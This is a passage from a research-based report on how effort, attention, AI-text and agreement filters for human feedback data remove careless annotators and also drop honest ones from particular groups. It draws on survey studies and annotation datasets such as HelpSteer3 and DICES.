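| Search and results | 26.5% | 14.6% | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Filters and sorting | 20.8% | 24.8% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Cart and checkout | 9.1% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 18.0% |
| Navigation and links | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Keyboard use and pop-up windows | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The recordings contained roughly 155 problems with search, and the written critiques about 50. For the cart and checkout, the written critiques contained slightly more problems than the recordings (about 67 compared with 53), even though there were fewer written critiques overall. The two sources therefore differ in the kinds of problems they contain as well as in the number. The categories describe parts of a site rather than kinds of fault, so two critiques in the same category may be about different things.

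Summaries show a similar pattern. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), experts found errors in 19 story summaries that the original annotators had passed as accurate, but missed errors that those annotators had caught in 11 others. Keeping only the experts' judgments would have lost the errors in those 11.

The website study also compared how useful the critiques from the four sources were. The agent reading the code produced by far the most. When another model used that agent's critiques to repair existing sites, the share of tasks that an agent could complete on them rose from 81% to 86% for one website-generating model and from 94% to 97% for the other. These were the best or joint best results for each model. But when Li and colleagues trained the two models on the repaired sites and had them build new ones, the code critiques lowered task completion from 78.8% to 71.7% for the first model and left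 the second almost unchanged. Training on sites repaired using problems inferred from recordings raised task completion to 84.8% for the first model and from 83.7% to 90.8% for the second. People's written critiques lowered the first model's result to 75.5% and raised the second's to 86.4%. The sources supplied very different numbers of critiques, which may account for some of these differences.

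## Whose feedback fails tests of effort?

Effort filters screen feedback by how the annotator worked, often without anyone reading the critique. Most of the evidence on who writes little, works fast or misses attention checks comes from surveys. Answering an open survey question is reasonably similar to writing a critique, because people must put a judgment into words in either task and can write very little. However, survey respondents earn a small reward or nothing, whereas an annotator who fails a check may lose paid work. Surveys are therefore better evidence of which groups an effort filter might affect than of how many annotators would fail it.

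### Who skips open questions, and who writes less

Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) covers 30 questions that Pew asked its panel of more than 10,000 randomly selected American adults between 2018 and 2021. The share of people who skipped a question ranged from 4% to 25%, with a median of 13%. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less education skipped more often than men, older adults, White adults and people with more education. Among people who leaned towards neither main political party, the median was 31%. Questions that asked for several sentences had higher skip rates (17%) than those that asked for a word or a short sentence (12%), but the gaps between groups were about the same.

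For 19 of the questions, Pew's researchers also measured how much people wrote when they did answer:

| Group | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 107 |
| Bachelor's degree | 102 |
| Some college | 89 |
| High school or less | 74 |
| Desktop or laptop computer | 113 |
| Tablet | 87 |
| Phone | 80 |

Answers from most other groups differed only slightly in length. A length filter would therefore mainly remove answers from less educated people and phone users. People of different sexes and races differed more in whether they answered at all than in how much they wrote. Paid annotators usually have to answer, so the figures on skipping are more relevant to remarks users volunteer during a chat.

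If answer lengths followed the exponential curve assumed earlier for Story-Critique, a 100-character minimum would keep 39% of answers from postgraduates and 26% of answers from people with a high school education or less. It would keep 41% of answers typed on computers and 29% of those typed on phones. The gaps partly overlap because less educated people are more likely to take surveys on a phone, as YouGov notes in an experiment on attention checks.

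The groups that skip questions also vary between surveys. Miller and Lambert (2014), in *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, compared 27,212 graduates of American arts schools and programmes on three open questions. Women were more likely than men to answer two of them, the reverse of Pew's result, and equally likely to answer the third. Asian respondents, people who had not been US citizens as students and people with children to support were less likely to answer all three, while retired and unemployed people were more likely to. The researchers suggest that time is part of the explanation, which would mean that people sometimes leave a box blank because they are busy rather than indifferent. People who answered the first and last questions were also slightly less satisfied with their school. With so many respondents, even tiny differences are statistically significant, and the paper gives no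 response rates by group, so it is better evidence of the direction of these differences than of their size.

### Short answers that are still clear

Length and speed only matter if they indicate something about content. *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* (Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann, 2020) compared all three in 29 German web surveys with 32,494 respondents. Each survey asked people to name the most important political problem facing the country. Coders marked about 88% of answers as interpretable, meaning that they named a problem. The rest were answers like "asdf" or "don't know".

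The table converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models into percentages. Each row compares people who were alike in the other characteristics measured.

| Comparison | Length of answer | Time taken | Share interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users with computer users | 15% shorter | 14% longer | No clear difference |
| Strong party supporters with people who support no party | 8% shorter | 9% longer | 6 points higher |
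| People in their fifties with people under 30 | 5% shorter | 28% longer | 8 points higher |
| Most educated with least educated | 12% longer | 5% longer | 4 points higher |
| People very interested in politics with those least interested | 23% longer | 26% longer | 13 points higher |

Length was a reasonable guide to content in the comparisons by education and interest in politics, but a poor one in the other three. A length filter would have removed more of the answers from phone users, strong party supporters and people in their fifties, even though coders found these answers at least as easy to interpret. Strong supporters may have written short answers because they knew what they thought. Phone users took longer to type and wrote fewer characters, so they could fail a length filter while passing a minimum time requirement.

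Answer length also failed to reveal fatigue. When the question came later in the questionnaire, people answered faster and were less likely to give an interpretable answer, but their answers were no shorter.

The education gap in interpretability narrowed slightly in the six months before and after a federal election. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is because political information is easier to recall then. An annotator's apparent effort may therefore depend partly on how familiar the subject is, and someone who looks careless when judging computer code might look diligent when judging a recipe.

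One word, such as "unemployment", could fully answer the question, and many of the surveys limited answers to 100 characters. A critique usually needs to be longer, although the exact correction of the tablet answer does not.

### An attention check and a time limit compared

In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom tested who reads a text by planting an instruction in a survey of the German Internet Panel, whose members come from a random sample of the population. The question asked how people would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union, but the text above it told them to click on the panel's logo instead of answering. Clicking on the logo normally does nothing, so people were very unlikely to do it unless they had read the instruction.

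Rettig and Blom randomly gave each of 4,026 people one of four versions of the text. The shortest contained only the instruction. The others placed it just before the final sentence of a longer passage, where someone skimming would probably miss it. They then compared the results with a commonly used minimum reading time, which treats anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word as inattentive. The minimum was 17 seconds for the shortest text and 104 seconds for the longest.

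| Text | Failed the attention check | Failed the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (58 words) | 20.6% | 14.6% |
| One paragraph | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Two paragraphs | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| Four paragraphs (347 words) | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The failure rate nearly tripled with longer texts, even though readers were assigned texts at random. Passing such a check therefore depends on the text as well as the reader. If the same applies to annotation, a project with long guidelines may classify as careless many people who would have read shorter ones. Longer texts did not consistently widen the gaps between groups.

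Rettig and Blom report the make-up of their sample before and after each filter, so retention rates can be calculated by rearranging the formula for a group's share. The last column shows how often the time limit flagged people who had passed the attention check.

| Group | Passed the attention check | Passed the time limit | Flagged as too fast despite passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | 52% | 56% | 13% |
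| High education (a degree) | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| Under 29 | 54% | 48% | 22% |
| Over 68 | 61% | 64% | 10% |
| Men | 57% | 56% | 15% |
| Women | 65% | 59% | 18% |
| Phone users | 66% | 61% | 16% |
| Computer and tablet users | 59% | 56% | 17% |

The time limit kept similar shares of the least and most educated people (56% and 57%) because it erred in opposite directions for the two groups. It wrongly flagged more of the educated people who had paid attention, since educated people tend to read faster. It also let through 23% of the least educated people who had failed the attention check, compared with 15% of the most educated. A developer who looked only at the make-up of the filtered data would conclude that the rule had no education bias.

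Errors in both tests affected young people. They failed the attention check more often than average, and those who passed it were more likely to be flagged by the time limit because they read fast.

No single time limit would have separated attentive from inattentive people, because their reading times overlapped, especially for the short texts. A stricter limit catches more people who skipped the text but also flags more fast readers. The limit and the check gave the same result for 82.9% of respondents. Another 10.2% were too fast but had passed the check, and the remaining 6.9% were slow enough but had failed it. Rettig and Blom advise against using a fixed time limit as the only measure of attention.

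The attention check isn't a perfect standard either. Someone with a settled opinion on the European Union could skip the text and still answer sincerely. Earlier research that Rettig and Blom cite found that a small share of people read such instructions but choose not to follow them.

Two of their other results concern how people work more than who they are. New recruits passed the attention check more often than people who had been on the panel for four to six years (66% compared with 56%), which is a concern for projects that rely on experienced survey-takers. Professional annotators might differ, since practice can also improve their work. Phone users, who write less in both the American and the German surveys, passed the check more often than people on other devices. A length filter could therefore reduce the share of phone users, while an attention check could increase it.

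Whether someone passes an attention check also depends on its layout and timing. In YouGov's experiment, the check told people to answer a question about politics by selecting both "very interested" and "not at all interested". Removing a line break between the instruction and the question raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The gain was larger on small screens, where the break had probably pushed part of the text out of view. Putting the check five and a half minutes into the survey instead of thirty seconds also raised the pass rate by about 7 points, although the researchers had expected people to tire. They conclude that attention varies over the course of a survey, so one failed check is weak grounds for discarding all of a person's work.

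### Mixed findings on age, sex and education

Rettig and Blom's review of earlier research shows little agreement about which survey respondents are inattentive. An influential 2014 study by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances of people who don't read survey questions found men less attentive than women, as did two other studies in the review, while three found no difference. Five studies, including the 2014 one, found younger people less attentive, and two did not. Four linked inattention to less education, but the 2014 study found barely any such link, and another got different results from different measures of attention.

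Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tests. An instruction hidden in a paragraph measures reading, while a question about the paragraph's content also measures comprehension, which is related to education. The number of tests also matters, since someone can fail one through a moment's distraction. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues discuss which items to use, and how many, in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*.

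The samples also differ, since almost all of the earlier studies used students or people who had signed up for paid surveys. Anyone can join a paid survey pool, and some people describe themselves falsely when they do. A high failure rate for a group may therefore be weak evidence about the people who really belong to it.

### When careless people claim to be someone else

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing people who answer without trying to be truthful. The Pew study surveyed 11,114 Americans from a pool of paid volunteers in November 2024. It let everyone finish, whatever they failed, so that Mercer could calculate what each filter would have done:

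- Trap questions. These asked about things almost nobody could have done, such as using an invented social network called Fizzypress, receiving payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, visiting the International Space Station, or serving on a rare class of icebreaker. One "yes" was enough to fail.
- Prescreening. A commercial system asked a few short questions, including an open one, and checked each person's device, location and browser for signs of fraud.
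- Voter-file matching. The survey asked for a name and home address, and the researchers looked for a matching entry in a national database of registered voters. Anyone without a match failed.

| | No filter | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic open answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
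| Average advantage of the option shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Many of the 15 questions concerned uncommon characteristics, so hardly any truthful person would say yes to ten of them. Sincere answers also shouldn't depend much on which option comes first. By both measures, the trap questions removed much of the bad data while discarding less than a fifth of the sample. This is good evidence that a well-designed effort filter can work. But Mercer notes that earlier studies found that time limits, rules against repeated answers and many ordinary attention checks miss most bogus respondents, and that some checks confuse honest people.

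Voter-file matching removed the most people and left the data worse. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and these people were mostly sincere. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves. An annotation project that requires personal documents or a linked social media account could likewise lose careful people who don't want to identify themselves. However, workers may be more willing to identify themselves to an employer than to a pollster.

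The trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than White ones, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both also flagged people under 30 especially often. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents, who often claim to belong to these groups, so the gaps don't necessarily show that the filters are heavily biased against real members. Researchers look for young and Hispanic people, so claiming to be young or Hispanic can qualify someone for more paid surveys. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, so people who say yes to everything are recorded as Hispanic.

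Respondents who falsely claim to belong to a group can inflate its measured removal rate. Suppose 200 respondents say they are Hispanic, but 60 of them are answering insincerely and are not Hispanic. The trap questions catch 54 of those 60 and mistakenly flag 7 of the 140 who are Hispanic. The filter therefore removes 61 of the 200, or 30.5% of the respondents who said they were Hispanic, but only 5% of those who are.

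Keeping insincere answers can harm the group more than removing them would. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think that the Holocaust was a myth. The figure, which made international news, was almost certainly wrong. The article attributes such errors to bogus respondents in polls that recruit paid volunteers. In a critique dataset, a spammer who falsely gives her age as 22 could likewise distort what young annotators seem to want from a model.

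Mercer infers the false claims from how people answered and could not check each person's identity, so some real young and Hispanic people may have failed as well. Rettig and Blom's results suggest that real young people do fail more often. The youngest members of the German panel had higher failure rates, even though people can join only by invitation and have little to gain by lying about their age. Pew's 2023 figures on skipping come from a randomly selected panel, so those differences probably also reflect what real members of the groups did.

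A developer who calculates retention rates by group should therefore ask how annotators were recruited and who recorded their background. If a vendor has verified ages and languages, a gap in retention is a reason to suspect the filter. If annotators described themselves on an open platform, the gap could instead come from false descriptions, and the developer needs other information to tell whether the filter is responsible.

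The same survey helps explain why earlier findings on education are mixed. The trap questions flagged college graduates most often, 11 points more than people with some college education. Prescreening flagged people with a high school education or less most often, 13 points more than college graduates. The respondents were the same, so the choice of test alone changed which group looked least reliable.

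Removing bad data can also move an average further from the truth if the remaining respondents are unrepresentative. Before filtering, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the presidential election that Trump had just won by about two points. Harris led by 3 points after filtering with trap questions, and by 6 after prescreening. The sincere respondents included too many Harris voters, and the insincere ones had partly offset this by disproportionately saying they had voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden, so Mercer suspects that many name the winner.

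### When a chatbot writes the critique

A long, detailed comment used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on it, but an annotator can now get one from a chatbot. She can paste in the question about the father's tablets and submit a fifty-word critique that names the wrong sum and gives the right one. That critique would pass filters for length and specificity, and it would meet a minimum time if she waited before submitting it. A chatbot can also follow the instructions in many attention checks, unless they require something outside the copied text, such as clicking on a logo.

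The critique might well be correct, since a current model can easily subtract 56 from 90. But the developer wanted a person's judgment, and the dataset would now contain a model's answer, under an annotator's name, to the question of whether the daughter should count the tablets in secret.

About 1% of survey answers to an open question were probably AI-written, according to a November 2024 figure from Mercer. This is best read as a minimum, because Mercer counted only answers that contained a phrase such as "As an AI" or had an overly formal style that seemed unlikely to be human, and warns that subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. The category for AI-written answers was added late. Human coders had first classed these answers as relevant to the question, so they met the usual standard of quality.

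More recent accounts describe a larger problem. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, from May 2026, refers to people using AI to fake survey responses at scale. In *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, Meneses reports that a widely publicised British survey on church attendance was withdrawn, and that experts warn paid respondents increasingly use AI tools. Both accounts concern surveys, and the rate of AI use among annotators could be higher or lower. Annotators write more, which makes a chatbot more tempting, but they have more to lose if an employer catches them.

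Developers can try to detect AI-written critiques by checking how the text was entered or how it reads, but either method can flag honest people. The prescreening system in Mercer's study checked whether an automated process had pasted in the answer. A cruder rule against all pasting would also flag an annotator who drafts her critiques in another program. It would flag one who writes in her first language and pastes in a software translation too, even though she used AI only to translate her own judgment.

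Detectors that judge the wording often flag text that a language model can easily predict. People writing in a second language may rely on common words and standard phrases, which are also predictable, and a formal style learned from textbooks could count against them too. This could matter for projects that require all critiques to be in English, as HelpSteer3 did.

The possible effect on a dataset can be worked out with invented error rates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 critiques, of which a chatbot wrote 100, native speakers wrote 600 and second-language writers wrote 300. A detector flags 90% of the chatbot's critiques, 1% of the native speakers' and 10% of the second-language writers'. It removes 126 critiques in all:

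| Source | Critiques | Removed | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Native speakers | 600 | 6 | 99% |
| Second-language writers | 300 | 30 | 90% |

Of the 126 critiques the detector removes, 36 (29%) were written by humans, and 30 of those 36 come from second-language writers. If the chatbot had written only 20 critiques and the human ones were unchanged, the detector would remove 18 of the chatbot's critiques and the same 36 human ones, so two thirds of the critiques it removed would be human-written.

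## Do agreement filters remove careless annotators or dissenting ones?

An agreement filter is meant to catch careless annotators using only their answers, without timing them or planting attention checks. The reasoning is that people who read carefully tend to give the same answer, while the answers of people who don't will scatter. Suppose careful annotators answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. Two of them will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but someone who answers at random will agree with either of them only 50% of the time. Over enough questions the difference becomes obvious, even if nobody knows the right answers in advance.

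In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic version of this idea, a model that estimates each annotator's error rate and the right answers together. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites earlier evidence that such models can produce high-quality data from non-experts and do better than a majority vote.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, shows why researchers want such a filter. Eight crowd workers labelled each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than expected, so the researchers inspected the work and found that several prolific workers weren't reading the posts. The platform's approval ratings had not kept these workers out. The researchers removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. With three labels, random answers would match about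 a third of the time, so this threshold put few honest dissenters at risk, but it could also miss spammers. For example, a worker who always chose "neither" would have passed easily, because most posts were "neither".

These filters are based on the assumptions that each question has one right answer and that a careful person will probably find it. Often one of these assumptions is false.

### Four causes of disagreement

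Suppose five annotators grade the tablet answer. Four call it "mostly helpful" and the fifth calls it "slightly helpful". Her grade could have any of four causes:

- Carelessness: she picked a grade without reading the answer.
- An ambiguous task: the guidelines don't say whether to judge advice that the user did not ask for, and she interprets them differently from the others.
- Different values: she thinks it is wrong to count a grown man's pills in secret, and the others don't mind.
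- Noticing what others missed: she did the subtraction and they did not.

The grade is the same in all four cases, but the right response differs. A developer should discard a careless grade, clarify an ambiguous guideline and record a difference in values. If the dissenting annotator was the only one who did the subtraction, the other four grades are unreliable.

A single grade is not enough to tell these causes of disagreement apart, but the pattern of disagreement over time can help. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. The researchers attribute this stable pattern to ambiguity, because people express criticism indirectly in such texts. In later batches,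 confusion rose across all pairs of labels, which the researchers blame on annotators working on autopilot and on poor scheduling.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models disagreed with each other more on texts that also divided people. Annotators' fatigue or haste can't explain disagreement between models, so ambiguous texts or instructions are the more likely cause.

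*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators had labelled as hate speech and others as only offensive. Each annotator had also highlighted the words that justified their label. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators who disagreed had evidently focused on the same words but differed on what counts as hate speech. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not tell whether these disagreements were cultural or personal.

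The fourth cause can also divide annotators by group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded insults that only members of the targeted group recognise. The majority then agree with each other because they have missed the insult.

For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Their original answers were identical for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, but people reviewing their own work may be reluctant to admit mistakes.

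Some honest judgments are not worth protecting, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some preference labels express no real preference. A filter that removed only those labels would lose little, but disagreement with other people does not show whether someone would repeat her own choice.

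### What divides people who compare AI answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of AI answers. The first, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. For the second, HelpSteer2, the researchers included the samples that NVIDIA's team had dropped for high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

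They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100% even without the two smallest categories.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
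| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

One ambiguous request was for the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what the server was designed to do, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either answer.

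The study's error category covers errors by the model, such as invented facts. Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators may fail to detect these errors or may differ over how much they matter. The category therefore partly measures the fourth cause, one person noticing what others missed, and it played a part in about a quarter of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite the study as evidence that fewer than 25% of disagreements should be attributed to pure annotation error, but the category does not measure annotation error alone.

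None of the ten categories of disagreement covers careless annotators. The researchers inferred the causes from the requests and answers, which don't show whether an annotator was careless. If someone picked at random between a long answer and a short one, the result would look like a disagreement about length. The study is therefore good evidence that annotators often have reasonable grounds to disagree, but weaker evidence that they acted on those grounds.

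Forcing people to pick one answer can also make people who agree appear to disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Malaysians 107 prompts on local matters, each with three AI answers to accept or reject individually. Three people judged each prompt. As an example of the problem, the paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Two people who accept both dates might pick different ones if they had to name the better answer, and an agreement filter would treat this as a conflict.

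For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. This shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not why. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two such answers. Participants' written reasons are better evidence for the researchers' view that the answers reflected different cultural and practical outlooks.

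### How three filters score annotators

Fleisig and colleagues tested what agreement filters remove. They compared three methods that score every annotator so that a developer can remove those with the lowest scores.

The simplest method uses Cohen's kappa, whose formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An annotator's score is her average kappa with the other annotators. Suppose Ann marks two of ten chatbot answers as unsafe. Bob reads nothing and marks all ten as safe. Cara reads carefully and marks four answers as unsafe, but not the same ones as Ann.

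| | Observed agreement with Ann | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Cara | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 | −0.36 |

If the other annotators resemble Ann, a kappa filter will remove Cara before Bob. An annotator who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary, but a careful dissenter can score below 0.

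CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two measures. The first is how similar the annotator's answers are to each other annotator's, and the second is how similar they are to everyone else's combined. Both give less weight to items that divide people, so disagreeing about an ambiguous item lowers an annotator's score less. The first measure also gives more weight to agreement with high-scoring annotators. Because the scores depend on each other, the method recalculates them until they stop changing.

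MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model of how people produce their answers. It assumes that an annotator gives the true answer with probability θ, her competence, and otherwise spams, meaning she answers from her own habits. If θ is 0.8 and she says "unsafe" 10% of the time when spamming, she will label a truly unsafe item correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. MACE uses only the answers to estimate the truths, competences and habits that best explain them. Because it assumes one truth per item, it tends to give a careful person who often disagrees with the others a low competence estimate.

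### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues ran all three methods on their two datasets with known spammers. In each dataset, every annotator had answered every question. In DICES-350, 123 people (19 of them spammers) rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The other dataset was a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 207 workers (40 of them spammers) used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of such work.

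The researchers first measured how accurately each method separated spammers from everyone else. Removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey workers correctly, because most of them are honest. A filter improves on that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. In the survey data, at least half of the people each method removed were honest at every cut-off, so no method was more accurate than removing nobody.

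In DICES, filtering annotators by kappa or MACE beat the baseline when it removed fewer than 10% of them, and worked best at around 2 to 4%, or two to five people. Filtering by CrowdTruth or at random soon fell below the baseline.

The filters also reduced the variety of opinion, which the researchers measured partly by entropy. A question that splits people evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and unanimity has none. CrowdTruth lowered entropy the most. Lower entropy could be a good sign if the filter were removing random answers, so the researchers also compared the average answer after filtering with the average among non-spammers. In the survey data, the gap between these averages hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of annotators, and widened after that. In DICES, it widened fastest under CrowdTruth. The researchers conclude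 that removing fewer than 5% of annotators works best.

The methods failed because real spammers did not behave as expected. Most gave answers that looked like anyone else's. Those who could be identified were less random than honest annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer to everything. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the real spammers with simulated ones:

- When the simulated spammers answered at random, all three methods worked well, and did best when they removed as many people as there were spammers.
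- When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. MACE found every one of them in DICES but also failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it seemed to be always right.

A check for repetition may therefore be more useful than one for disagreement. *CEI* (2026), a dataset of emotions implied in conversations, flagged annotators who chose the same emotion for more than 80% of scenarios. It also flagged contradictions, such as joy combined with a strongly negative rating. In 31.3% of scenarios, all three annotators chose different emotions, but the researchers treated this as a reason for expert review, not as a sign of poor work.

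CrowdTruth did better in an earlier study, Balayn and Bozzon's *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), which applied it to Wikipedia comments that workers had rated for toxicity. The researchers checked by hand the labels of 60 workers with very high or very low scores. CrowdTruth's scores closely matched their own judgment when they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic (mean squared error 0.01), but less closely on the original five-point scale (0.31). The method seems to work best when the question is simple enough for careful people to agree. Even with two categories, it found spammers but could not separate workers who made occasional mistakes from those with a valid minority view. After the researchers removed the spammers, only 10.5% of the remaining workers always agreed with the majority, so some dissent was normal.

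These studies concern ratings, and it's uncertain how far they apply to critiques. In both of Fleisig and colleagues' datasets, annotators made judgments on which honest people differ, whereas disagreement about arithmetic is more likely to mean that someone is wrong. Their list of known spammers may also contain errors, because it relies on checks by the datasets' makers. Limiting removal to 5% would also leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES, where 5% is six people.

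### A lone critic among five

For each answer, NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3 keeps the three critiques whose grades agree most, rather than scoring annotators across many answers. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error that each of five annotators independently has a 30% chance of noticing. Those who notice it give one grade, and the rest give another.

| Number who notice | Probability | Which critiques the rule keeps |
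|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | Three that miss the error |
| 1 | 36.0% | Three that miss the error |
| 2 | 30.9% | Three that miss the error |
| 3 or more | 16.3% | Three that mention the error |

At least one of the five annotators notices the error in 83% of cases, but a critique that mentions it remains after filtering in only 16%. If the developer had hired three annotators and kept every critique, the dataset would have recorded the error in 66% of cases (1 − 0.7³). Hiring two more people and then selecting by agreement therefore makes the dataset much less likely to record the error.

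The result depends heavily on how hard the error is to see:

| Chance that each annotator notices | Someone notices | A critique of the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

The same arithmetic explains why the rule appeals to developers. If each annotator has a 10% chance of imagining a fault in a sound answer, at least one will do so for 41% of sound answers, but the false complaint will survive for only 1%. Wang and colleagues adopted the rule because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. This can be true even if the rule discards most correct reports of subtle errors.

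Suppose five annotators independently review 1,000 answers. Of these, 200 contain an error that each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing. The other 800 are sound, but each annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly criticising them. About 72 of the faulty answers and 262 of the sound ones will have exactly one critic, so 78% of these lone critics are mistaken. Requiring at least three annotators to agree reduces the number of sound answers with a false complaint from 328 to 7, but it also reduces the number of faulty answers with a correct complaint from 166 to 33. Inspecting outliers would reveal the mistaken critics but not the share of correct complaints that the rule had removed.

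The example is simpler than the real project, which used three to five annotators per answer and five grades. An annotator who notices an error but still calls the answer "mostly helpful" may well pass the filter. Wang and colleagues keep three critiques instead of one because people who give similar grades may find different faults. The critic most at risk of removal is one who gives a lower grade because of a fault the others missed.

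Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, make a similar assumption about lone dissenters. To test whether models can predict disagreement, they selected items on which at least two annotators opposed the majority, because such disagreement is less likely to be noise. This is a sensible precaution against carelessness, but in the example above it would exclude every case where only one person noticed the error.

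As with HelpSteer2's ratings, high agreement after filtering is partly a result of the filtering. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins will match, so keeping only three matching results always produces perfect agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a less extreme case in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar preferences for each pair of answers and dropped pairs on which those three were still far apart.

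*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) treats a figure calculated after filtering as describing the filtered subset, not as a corrected value for the whole dataset. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, recommends also reporting how widely the labels are spread.

### Separating group differences from spam

A filter could do better if it allowed for disagreement between groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE to do this by assuming that each item has one true answer per group instead of one for everybody. The model also assumes that attentive annotators give their own group's answer, while spammers answer out of habit. If most of the younger annotators object to the advice about secret counting and most of the older ones don't, the model can treat both answers as genuine and measure each person's competence against their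 own group.

The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 annotators, with about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how much spam there was. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE and the other older methods got worse at recovering the minority's opinion, while NUTMEG still recovered most of it.

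The model needs enough people from each group. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not. Part of the reason is that random assignment often leaves the minority out:

| Minority's share of annotators | Labels per item | Items with no label from the minority |
|---|---|---|
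| 30% | 5 | 17% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% |

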